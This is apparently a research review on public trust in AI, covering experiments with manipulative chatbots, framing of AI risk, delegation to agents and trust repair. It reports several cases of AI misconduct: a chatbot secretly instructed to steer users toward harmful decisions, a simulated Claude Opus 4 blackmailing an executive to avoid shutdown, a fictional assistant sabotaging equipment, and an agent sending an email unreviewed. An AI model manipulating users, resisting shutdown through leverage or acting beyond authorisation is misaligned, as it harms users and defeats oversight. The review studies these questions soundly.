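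People notice manipulation when it is crude enough. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of a manipulative chatbot on 12 volunteers, who often recognised the manipulation without help. The researchers then made the chatbot subtler for their main experiment.

### What people do once they know

The main experiment tested DISARM, a chat interface that warns users about manipulation as it happens. In it, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about, such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. Smith and colleagues adapted this setup from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), which tested assistants with hidden aims such as promoting products, extracting personal data or making users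 dependent.

About half of the participants used the chatbot without any warning. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies in which it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to see the manipulative words, the tactic (such as flattery) and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting, while those with warnings moved 3.3 points. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the warnings did not make people less sure of their views.

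Warnings sharply reduced trust in the chatbot. Average agreement that it had good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of how ethical and reliable it was fell by about as much, while ratings of how capable it was fell less. This fits the idea that people distinguish a machine's ability from its motives, though far from completely, since they also rated it as less capable.

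Smith and colleagues also asked participants to describe in their own words what the chatbot had been trying to achieve, but left the answers out of their main results, so the rating of its intentions is the best available measure of the goal people ascribed to it. When participants saw warnings, the average rating was only slightly below the middle of the scale, and opinions varied widely. The typical user seems to have become unsure about the chatbot's intentions rather than convinced that they were bad, even though the warnings named hidden aims.

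Many users also behaved much as before. In the group with warnings, 40% of messages showed no resistance, another 28% disputed what the chatbot said, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. The warnings reduced people's intention to act on the advice, but by less than they reduced belief in the chatbot's good intentions. Because participants had to send at least seven messages, the experiment couldn't measure how many would otherwise have left the chat.

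The experiment had no honest chatbot, so the warnings were always justified, and the results don't show whether DISARM helps people distinguish good advisers from bad ones or just makes them suspicious of any adviser with a warning attached. The labels also drew on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which users would not normally have. When the researchers tried to detect manipulation from the text alone, their AI classifier's results hardly matched human judgements.

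At the end, the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim. Both groups then thought less of its advice, and they also had a lower opinion of AI assistants in general than before the experiment. Discovering that one system is misaligned may therefore damage trust in others that are not misaligned. Everyone both talked to the chatbot and learned its aim, so it is unclear how much each contributed to this drop.

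Information about a conflict of interest had much less effect on the book buyers. In one version of that experiment, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored". 55% still chose one, not significantly fewer than the 61% who did so without labels. Participants could also exchange their book for $1, and 30% to 39% kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. That was roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep the book, though Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest.

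A likely reason for the difference is that a sponsored book may still be a good book, whereas DISARM told users that the chatbot was manipulating them towards a harmful end, which gave them a reason to reject the advice itself. The experiments on wrong answers fit this explanation. When Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one that had always been right. People seem to respond more to evidence that following an AI harms them than to being told that it serves somebody else. Such evidence is easy to get for a physics question, but someone who takes an AI's advice on a pension may have to wait thirty years for it.

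## Experiments with warnings, wording and reports of misbehaving AI

People usually hear about AI deception through the news, so researchers have also tested how people respond to different texts about AI. Describing AI in human terms makes little difference. Explicit warnings make people think AI is more dangerous, and a story about one AI's misconduct lowers their opinion of other AIs. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether a real report of AI misconduct, by itself, makes people trust AI less.

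### Describing AI in human terms

Critics object when companies and journalists write that AI "thinks" or "decides". They worry that such language leads readers to overestimate AI and rely on it too much. The word "hallucination", for example, may suggest that a model that makes a false statement has perceived something. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of such language, was one of the researchers.

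The 954 participants, mostly from South Africa and the United Kingdom, chose between two fictional products in each of eight pairs, such as two recommendation services or two health diagnosis tools. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a human-like description, and the other had a plain one. The human-like descriptions presented the products as thinking, acting independently or communicating, or used biological terms such as "neurons". Each participant said which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, which would give its users better results, or both.

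Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions. If the wording made no difference, people should have chosen the human-like description about half the time, even if they all preferred the same product. By a rough calculation, the experiments collected about 5,000 choices about personal trust, so even a 52% to 48% split would probably have been detectable.

The wording seemed to matter more for some products than for others, but Inie and colleagues had matched types of language to products arbitrarily, so it is hard to tell whether the language or the product was responsible. The choices also don't show how much people trusted either product. Someone asked to choose between two self-driving cars might want neither, and some participants explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils.

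For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had 815 American participants, none with a background in computer science, each read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the articles to describe the AI in more or less human-like terms. In the articles on language models, for example, participants read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A smaller group of 97 read unedited articles warning about the dangers of AI.

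Participants answered questions before and after reading. The table shows the average change on three five-point scales.

| What people read | Humans could lose control of AI | Testing can make AI safe | AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain wording | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
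| Recommendation systems, plain wording | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings about AI | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

Human-like wording changed each of these results by only about 0.03 points on average across the two technologies. It also had almost no effect on how much people blamed the AI itself when its use led to harm. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. For 12 of their 13 measures, the results were about four to nine times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size they considered meaningful.

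The subject of the articles seems to have mattered more than the wording. Agreement that humans could lose control fell in both groups, probably because the later questions contained stronger claims, such as that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. But it fell about 0.37 points less among people who had read about language models than among those who had read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference directly. It may be because the articles on language models discussed how little researchers understand them.

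These results are compatible with the experiments on perceived mind, such as the one in which players entrusted more money to a robot after reading that it could plan. Those players learned about an ability, whereas Hou and colleagues tried to change only the wording of the articles and keep the facts the same. Most of their participants had also used a chatbot already and could draw on their own experience. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could still build up over years of reading about AI in human terms.

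### Warnings of catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied the effect of explicit warnings in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style similar across groups.

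People who read about threats to humanity's survival rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but this was not significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction was important because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

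Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The second experiment gave this idea some support, since readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, and a rough calculation suggests that any real fall was no more than about 0.2 points. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the research is evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but adds that warnings of catastrophe could still affect which problems institutions study, fund and regulate.

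Hoes and Gilardi measured how dangerous people think AI is, which is different from how much they trust it. Someone may believe that a future AI could escape human control but still trust today's chatbot to draft emails. The researchers also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the main article reports only how people rated AI's risks and benefits.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment in a nationally representative survey, looked at policy. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported AI more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Pictures made no difference, even when they showed menacing AIs from films. The difference in support between the two groups of readers doesn't show how much each text changed people's minds.

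Noah Wilson reports much larger effects in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that calls for a mass movement for safe AI. After spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79% of participants in his pilot experiment said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are weak evidence because participants judged for themselves whether their views had changed, and people who have just read an argument for regulation can easily guess which answer its author hopes for.

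Support for regulation can also change for reasons unrelated to machine agency. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that positive messages about AI's effects on energy and the climate reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. If support for regulation rose after people read about a deceptive AI, researchers would therefore have to check whether other bad news about AI had the same effect.

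Warnings can also come just before people use a system. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some saw a general warning first and others saw none. In the second study, a third group saw the warning and also learned the chatbot's motives. The researchers measured participants' general trust in AI before and after the conversation. They could therefore compare the effects of a general warning with those of knowing a particular chatbot's motives.

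### Mistrust of AI advances

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, asked directly about trust. Their sample came from a panel that represents American adults, which makes it better than most in this field. In March and April 2024, 1,491 people read three short texts, one each on language, medicine and romantic relationships. One group read about AI and the other about scientific advances that did not involve AI. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted the "innovation/advance" on a five-point scale.

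| Subject | AI text | Text on other science | How much lower trust was for AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language from rhythm | 0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The role of brain chemistry in love | 1.22 |

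People trusted the AI advance less in all three cases, but the texts differed in much more than whether they involved AI. Trusting research on brain chemistry probably means believing that it is true, whereas trusting Replika may mean being willing to confide in it or approving of people falling in love with software. A reader could therefore believe the whole text about Replika and still give it the lowest trust score.

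The two medical texts are the fairest comparison because both described a new way to fight cancer, and they produced the smallest difference in trust. That difference was mostly among women, who trusted the AI advance 0.35 standard deviations less than the other one, compared with 0.03 for men. Nikolova and Angrisani estimate that people's feelings about the medical advances, their understanding of them and the benefits they expected explain about 90% of the difference. Lower excitement about AI accounted for more of this than fear did. The researchers did not randomly assign these reactions, so people may have been less excited about the algorithm because they already mistrusted it.

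The experiment also can't show that learning about AI lowered anyone's trust, because nobody rated their trust before reading and every group read something. People may have started with a low opinion of chatbot companions and kept it. The texts also didn't vary how independently the AI acted or whose interests it served, so the results reveal little about why people mistrusted it.

### One AI's misconduct and the reputation of others

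Fiction lets researchers control what a machine does wrong. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) wrote a story about an assistant, described as either a chatbot or a human, in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto the company's equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Its colleagues couldn't work, and some were scolded. In the other version, the assistant followed the normal procedure to install ordinary software.

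In the first experiment, about 720 Americans rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, such as breaking the law after someone in authority had told it not to. They then rated assistants of the same kind in general. The misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants in general and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants in general. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Manoli and colleagues write that the misconduct affected ratings of the guilty chatbot more than ratings of the guilty human, but the averages they report show a larger effect for the human.

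In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and was either an AI or a human. Participants rated AIs and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its misconduct lowered their opinion of all AIs, but the same misconduct by a human did not affect their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, and suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are all alike. That would fit the idea that people can see machines as a group opposed to their own.

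People may generalise from one AI system's misconduct to other systems for reasons other than prejudice. They have met thousands of other humans, so they learn very little about humanity from a story about one more, but many know only a few AI systems. AI systems also have more in common than people do, because developers train them by similar methods and millions of people may use copies of the same model. Misconduct by one system can therefore be real evidence about others.

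A more serious limitation for studying trust is that the misbehaving assistant caused a lot of damage and the other caused none, so readers may have been reacting partly to the damage. To separate an integrity failure from a competence failure, the researchers would have needed a third version in which the assistant downloaded the same software by mistake. Mistakes can also hurt the reputation of other AI systems. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, on wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. People generalised more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people.

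Manoli and colleagues also measured people's beliefs about how AIs behave, but not their willingness to depend on them. Discovering misconduct may reduce trust too, since participants thought less of AI assistants in general after Smith and colleagues revealed their chatbot's hidden aim. But these participants had just talked to the chatbot, and might have reacted less strongly to a news story about it.

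### The missing test with real reports

Hou and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing a real report, because one of the three articles it used as warnings was Anthropic's 2025 account of how its model Claude Opus 4 behaved in a simulated company. Anthropic gave the model access to the company's emails, which revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in such scenarios and found that models from every developer sometimes behaved harmfully.

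Comparing people who read the warnings with people who read neutral articles about language models shows the effect better than the before-and-after change alone. By a rough calculation, the warnings lowered both confidence in safety testing and opinions of AI's effect on society by about half a point on a five-point scale. They may also have raised agreement that humans could lose control of AI by about 0.2 points. Hou and colleagues' own analysis was inconclusive on that question because it only compared answers before and after reading, and the questions asked afterwards contained stronger claims.

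It is unclear how much of this effect came from the blackmail story. The other two articles were an overview of catastrophic risks and a news story about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google and warned about the technology. Either might have alarmed readers on its own. Claude's blackmail also took place in a simulation, and the article stated that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The researchers did not ask whether people trusted AI, would use it or wanted stricter laws.

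They did ask who was responsible when using AI led to harm. Both before and after reading the warnings, people on average ranked the user as most responsible, followed by the developer and then the AI itself. There was no clear sign that reading about a machine pursuing its own ends shifted blame towards the AI. However, the questions described people using AI carelessly or maliciously, or relying on its mistakes, so readers had little reason to apply what they had learned about blackmail.

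No other published experiment appears to have shown people a real report of an AI deceiving someone, resisting shutdown or breaking into a system and then measured their trust or policy support. This is a serious gap, because such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether misaligned behaviour reduces public trust in AI. Polls taken after real incidents can't replace it, because they have no comparison group.

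Researchers who run such a test will have to choose policy questions on which answers have room to change. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, found that 86% already wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. A report about an AI resisting shutdown could do little to raise that figure. It would have more room to change answers about whether to ban more powerful AI or allow it under mandatory safety standards, since only 21% chose the ban in the same poll.

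Future studies will also have to contact participants again to see how their reactions change. Inie, Hou, Hoes, Nikolova, Manoli and their colleagues all measured reactions in the same session that people read the texts. An alarmed reader may forget the story within days, or may read more like it and become more worried.

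## Control, overstepping and repair when decisions are handed to AI

People are more willing to hand a decision to a machine if they can approve the result or change it, even slightly. They object when a machine takes a step on their behalf that they can't undo, and when a government comes to depend on AI decisions that nobody can check or reverse. An apology or explanation can win back some trust after a mistake, but it is less clear that either works after a machine has deceived or disobeyed someone.

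### Being able to adjust an algorithm

"Algorithm aversion" is people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect, even if it does better than a person. In experiments from 2015, most people willingly relied on a forecasting algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. Many then preferred a human's forecasts, including some who recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average.

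Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they had some control over its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

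A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. Among those who couldn't change them, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68% of those who could move it by only 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles makes little difference when the typical error is 17.5, so people seem to want some say in the result rather than a lot. They also adjusted the forecasts less than they were allowed to, by an average of 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and 1.3 when it was 2.

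Control also seems to help after people have seen errors. In a third experiment, participants made ten forecasts and learned how well they had done before choosing a method for ten more. Those who had been free to modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied, thought more highly of the model and were more likely to use an algorithm again. The first two experiments found no notable differences between the groups in how confident people were in the model, so control can increase reliance without clearly changing what people think of a model.

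This preference for control may have little to do with machines. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts if they could modify them.

Later studies have mostly supported the original result. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked people to predict how many bikes a scheme would rent out in a given hour. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could shift the predictions by up to 50 bikes. About half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather, the time of day and other information. The graphs made no significant difference, but only about 180 people faced this choice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

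Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a smaller effect when 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and being able to adjust the recommendations increased its share by 7 percentage points. The effect may have been smaller because they were choosing between two advisers instead of deciding whether to give up their own forecasts.

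Giving people control can make decisions better or worse. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, it improved forecasts because it led people to use a model that forecast better than they did. In Sele and Chugunova's, it reduced accuracy because people were less likely to step in when a recommendation was far off. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system, and wrong advice affected their judgements. Being able to correct an AI may make people comfortable with it without making them good at catching its errors.

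### When an agent takes the last step itself

Unlike a forecasting model, which only produces a number, an AI agent can act before its user can correct it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how 20 computer science students reacted to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students all knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. Each student used OpenClaw for five tasks and rated it from 1 to 5 after every task.

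| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the task was the email, which OpenClaw sent without showing it to them first. Most still thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people regret that an agent went beyond what they would have authorised, even if it did the work well. They conclude that the students were dissatisfied because the agent overstepped, not because it made errors.

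The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The task was to draft and send an email, so the agent arguably did what it was told. One student admitted asking OpenClaw to send the message but still thought it should have waited for someone to review it. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so the quality of the work may explain some of the lost trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the email was the first one in which they saw the agent affect another person.

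A clearer case of overstepping seems to have damaged trust less. While planning the schedule, OpenClaw also saved a file, and 8 of the 20 students said this surprised them. Average trust on that task was still 3.85, about the same as on tasks without such overstepping. Perhaps an extra file bothers people less than an email a professor has read because they can delete the file but can't take back the email.

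The stakes alone don't explain the reaction to the email. Submitting the wrong assignment could hurt a student's grade, but students were fairly relaxed about that task, in which the agent only recommended a file and left them to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues say they can't tell whether people objected to the email because it was irreversible, because another person would see it, or for some other reason. To test whether exceeding instructions matters in itself, researchers would need to have every agent send the same email after telling some to send it and others only to draft it.

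The students knew the email went to a test account, so they might have reacted more strongly if a real professor had received it. After the session, 18 of them rated OpenClaw as riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 rated it as more capable. None refused to use it in future, and 15 asked for better previews of what it was about to do.

### What people say they would delegate

Students who had just watched an agent send an email may be more cautious than people who only imagine one doing so. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. For one task in each area, participants rated, among other things, how much an AI should do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

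People wanted AI to do the most in travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37), and the least in mental health and emotional support (1.51). In communication, 25% of answers favoured letting AI do the entire task, the highest share of any area. This contrasts with the students' wish to approve an email before it was sent, although the survey question did not cover whether people wanted to check the result.

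People trusted an AI agent less (3.02 on a five-point scale) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of the two (3.43). Trust was closely related to how much people would delegate. A person who trusted the AI one point more wanted it to do more of the task, by about 0.47 points, after the researchers accounted for the area of life, the respondent's background and other ratings. People wanted AI to do slightly less when they feared that handing over the task would make life less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

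These are correlations between answers to one questionnaire, so people who like the idea of delegating a task may also say they trust the AI to do it. Wheeler and colleagues also asked whether the AI might serve its provider's business goals over the user's needs, but left this question out of their main model. The survey therefore doesn't show whether people who suspect a conflict of interest delegate less.

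Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work but people keep the final say over important decisions. Some written answers fit this description, such as one from a person who wanted an agent to arrange an appointment but ask before confirming it. Of the answers, 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself and 26% asked for both. But only 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did.

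The other 91% may still want the final say, because the question only asked how they would like the AI to do the task. People may assume they can stop an assistant they are using, and mention approval only after seeing an agent act without it. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. More than half used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive attitude towards AI.

### Governments that can't take a decision back

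People can choose whether to use an AI agent themselves, but they can't choose whether the tax office uses one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) studied how people in the United Kingdom react when government delegates tasks to AI. They drew on principal-agent theory, which describes what can go wrong when one party hands a task to another that it can't fully monitor. They expected people to worry about AI that nobody can understand, that the government can no longer do without, or whose decisions citizens can't challenge.

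The experiment's 1,201 participants each read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned them one of five descriptions. In the human version of the tax description, officials checked returns by hand, which was slow and led to occasional mistakes. In the favourable AI version, a system checked each return in seconds, which sped up refunds and saved money.

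The other three versions repeated these benefits and added a problem:

- **Dependency:** The tax office had laid off so many staff that those who remained couldn't find the cause of errors in self-employed people's returns. It could hardly go back to human checks.
- **Contestability:** Overworked officials approved the AI's decisions without reviewing them. The AI also handled the first objection, so citizens had to go to court before a person would look at their case.
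- **Assessability:** The manufacturer kept the AI's criteria secret, and the AI gave no reasons for its decisions. Critics suspected that it favoured the wealthy.

After each description, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the government to decide well and act in citizens' interests. They also rated how strongly they felt that the country was losing control over important decisions and that anonymous forces were deciding things that affected their lives.

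The favourable AI version increased trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but also the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 to about 4.5. People can therefore think better of a government that uses AI and still feel that they have less influence over it. In experiments on people's own agents, by contrast, trust and the feeling of control mostly rose or fell together.

All three problems lowered trust below its level in the human version, even though participants had also read about the benefits. The feeling of lost control rose to 5.43 for both dependency and assessability, and to 5.36 for contestability. Acceptance also fell, with between 66% and 71% of people wanting the state to use less AI after reading about one of these problems.

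Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which a government wins support for AI because it works well, then loses that support as people discover what they have given up. The experiment's results are consistent with this, but it didn't follow anyone over time. Participants learned about the benefits and problems within a few minutes, whereas citizens might have received fast refunds for years before anything went wrong.

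It is also unclear how much of the reaction was to AI. The human tax office was slow and the AI one was fast, so the speed may have raised people's trust in the government. No version described a human bureaucracy that gave no reasons, ignored objections or had lost its experts, which might have been just as unpopular. The wording was far from neutral. The contestability version ended by calling the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus", which could make almost any institution sound bad.

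The descriptions changed the beliefs they were meant to change. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read about dependency agreed much more strongly that the government could no longer function without AI, and those who read about contestability were less confident that they could challenge an unfair decision. But each description combined several complaints, and the descriptions had effects of almost the same size, so people may have been responding to bad news in general rather than to each problem separately.

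None of the AI systems in the tax descriptions disobeyed anyone or had goals of its own. People felt they were losing control because managers had cut staff and a company kept secrets. Making such a system perfectly obedient would not remove these objections, because citizens would still need someone who could understand a decision and overturn it.

### How quickly people learn what an AI can do

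People can use their control well only if they learn when an AI is likely to be wrong. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how quickly people learn this. In the experiment, 240 Americans checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten problems of each kind. They could answer each problem themselves or let an AI answer it. The researchers had scripted the AI to get 30% of the grammar problems, 60% of the trip-planning problems and 90% of the picture questions right.

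After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief in the light of new evidence. In their version of the rule, the change should be:

change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (weight of the initial belief + answers seen so far)

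The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The weight is the number of past answers the person's initial belief counts for. Suppose someone starts by thinking the AI is right 70% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers. If the AI then gets its first answer wrong, her belief should change by (0 − 0.70) ÷ (9 + 1), or −0.07, which takes it to 63%.

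On average, participants changed their beliefs by only 52% as much as the rule required, so the person in the example would have gone down to about 66%. If people revise their beliefs this slowly, an AI with a good reputation can make several mistakes before people stop relying on it, and one with a bad reputation has to do well for a long time to recover. As in He, Shorrer and Xia's model of delegation, a user may underestimate how far an AI's preferences differ from hers, and she would also take longer to learn how large the difference is.

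The figure of 52% is less certain than it seems, because the researchers couldn't observe how much weight people gave their initial beliefs. They inferred this by asking people in advance how they would revise their estimate after one right or one wrong answer. Many people find such questions hard, and random errors in their answers would make them look slower to learn than they were. The main analysis left out more than half of the trials, partly because some answers made no sense. Less strict analyses that kept more trials gave similar figures of 47% to 49%.

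Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, since success at grammar is weak evidence of skill with pictures. But participants knew they were using the same AI, and it isn't obviously irrational to expect an assistant that is bad at one thing to be somewhat worse at another.

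People delegated more when they believed the AI was accurate and less when they felt confident in their own ability. In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, in which a few errors put people off an algorithm, people often avoided one they still thought was better than a person. They may have changed what they did more than what they believed, so algorithm aversion may be compatible with slow learning.

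This experiment concerns only competence, because the scripted AI was sometimes wrong but never dishonest. People could average each error with the other results. If an assistant lied about what it had done, users might change their minds about it without waiting for ten more examples.

### Repairing trust after errors and after misconduct

The difference between competence and integrity failures should also affect which remedies work. An apology expresses regret but also admits fault. If Kim and colleagues are right about how people judge character, admitting fault should do little harm after a competence failure but confirm dishonesty after an integrity failure. Experiments on people fit this reasoning. *Denial and Empathy* reports that apologies repaired trust better than denials after competence failures, while denials worked better after integrity failures. Refusing to comment also worked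 poorly after an integrity failure.

Some evidence suggests that people react to machines in the same way. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites research in which integrity failures by automated systems reduced trust more than competence failures did. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which an apology helped to repair trust after an error that people attributed to a robot's lack of competence. It also describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several explanations or none. Blaming outside circumstances was the most effective explanation, and blaming the robot's integrity the least.

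Because people in Bai and Chen's study heard different reasons for the same kind of disobedience, the result suggests that people care why a machine ignored them as well as whether it did. It also shows how attempts to repair trust can mislead people, since a robot that blames outside circumstances may win back trust whether or not its explanation is true.

Denial seems to work less well for machines than for people. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that robots did better when they apologised and accepted blame than when they denied it, and that denial was sometimes worse than no response. Perhaps this is because denial works only when people are unsure what happened, and someone who has just watched a robot fail has little reason to be unsure. Logs that record a software agent's every step would remove doubt in the same way.

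The evidence on explanations is mixed. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, cites an experiment in which Esterwood and Robert found that explanations repaired a robot's perceived integrity better than apologies, promises or denials. However, *When Robots Say No* describes work by the same researchers on repeated failures, in which no response fully restored trust or the robot's perceived integrity. These results are compatible, because explanations can work better than the other responses and still leave trust lower than before. Repetition also seems to matter, since *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises restore a robot's perceived ability and integrity less effectively as failures accumulate. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that timing, the severity of the failure and how human-like the robot is could also explain why experiments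 disagree.

*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than when it failed again after a simpler response. This may be because a broken promise turns a competence failure into an integrity failure. A robot that drops a second box after promising not to may seem unreliable in what it says as well as clumsy.

Actions, as well as words, can help repair trust. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that combining an apology with an explanation is among the most effective responses to a robot's failure. It also reports that people trust a robot more if it tries to fix the problem than if it does nothing, even if the fix is imperfect. It is less clear what would count as a fix after an integrity failure. An agent that secretly spent its user's money could return it, but the user would still have reason to wonder what else the agent had done.

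These comparisons are rough. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* notes that an apology can include regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness, so two experiments on "apology" may test quite different things. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* points out that a failure of competence can also make people doubt a party's integrity, which makes the two kinds of failure hard to separate. Most of this research also uses robots in laboratories, where a lie or a broken rule has little consequence for the participant.

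There is even less evidence on whether giving people back control repairs trust after misconduct. Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment suggests that control helps people keep using a model that makes mistakes but doesn't deceive them. No comparable experiment appears to have let people approve an AI's actions after it deceived them. Control might help less in that case, because users often depend on the AI to tell them what they are approving. A user can read an email before it goes out, but if an agent summarizes forty documents for her, she has to trust that it hasn't left anything out.

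Stricter limits could also make reassurance less effective. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes research by Lyons and colleagues in which a robot benefited most from expressing good intentions when it had the most freedom to act on them. A developer that restricts an agent after it misbehaves might therefore gain less from saying the agent means well, although users would also have less need to believe it.

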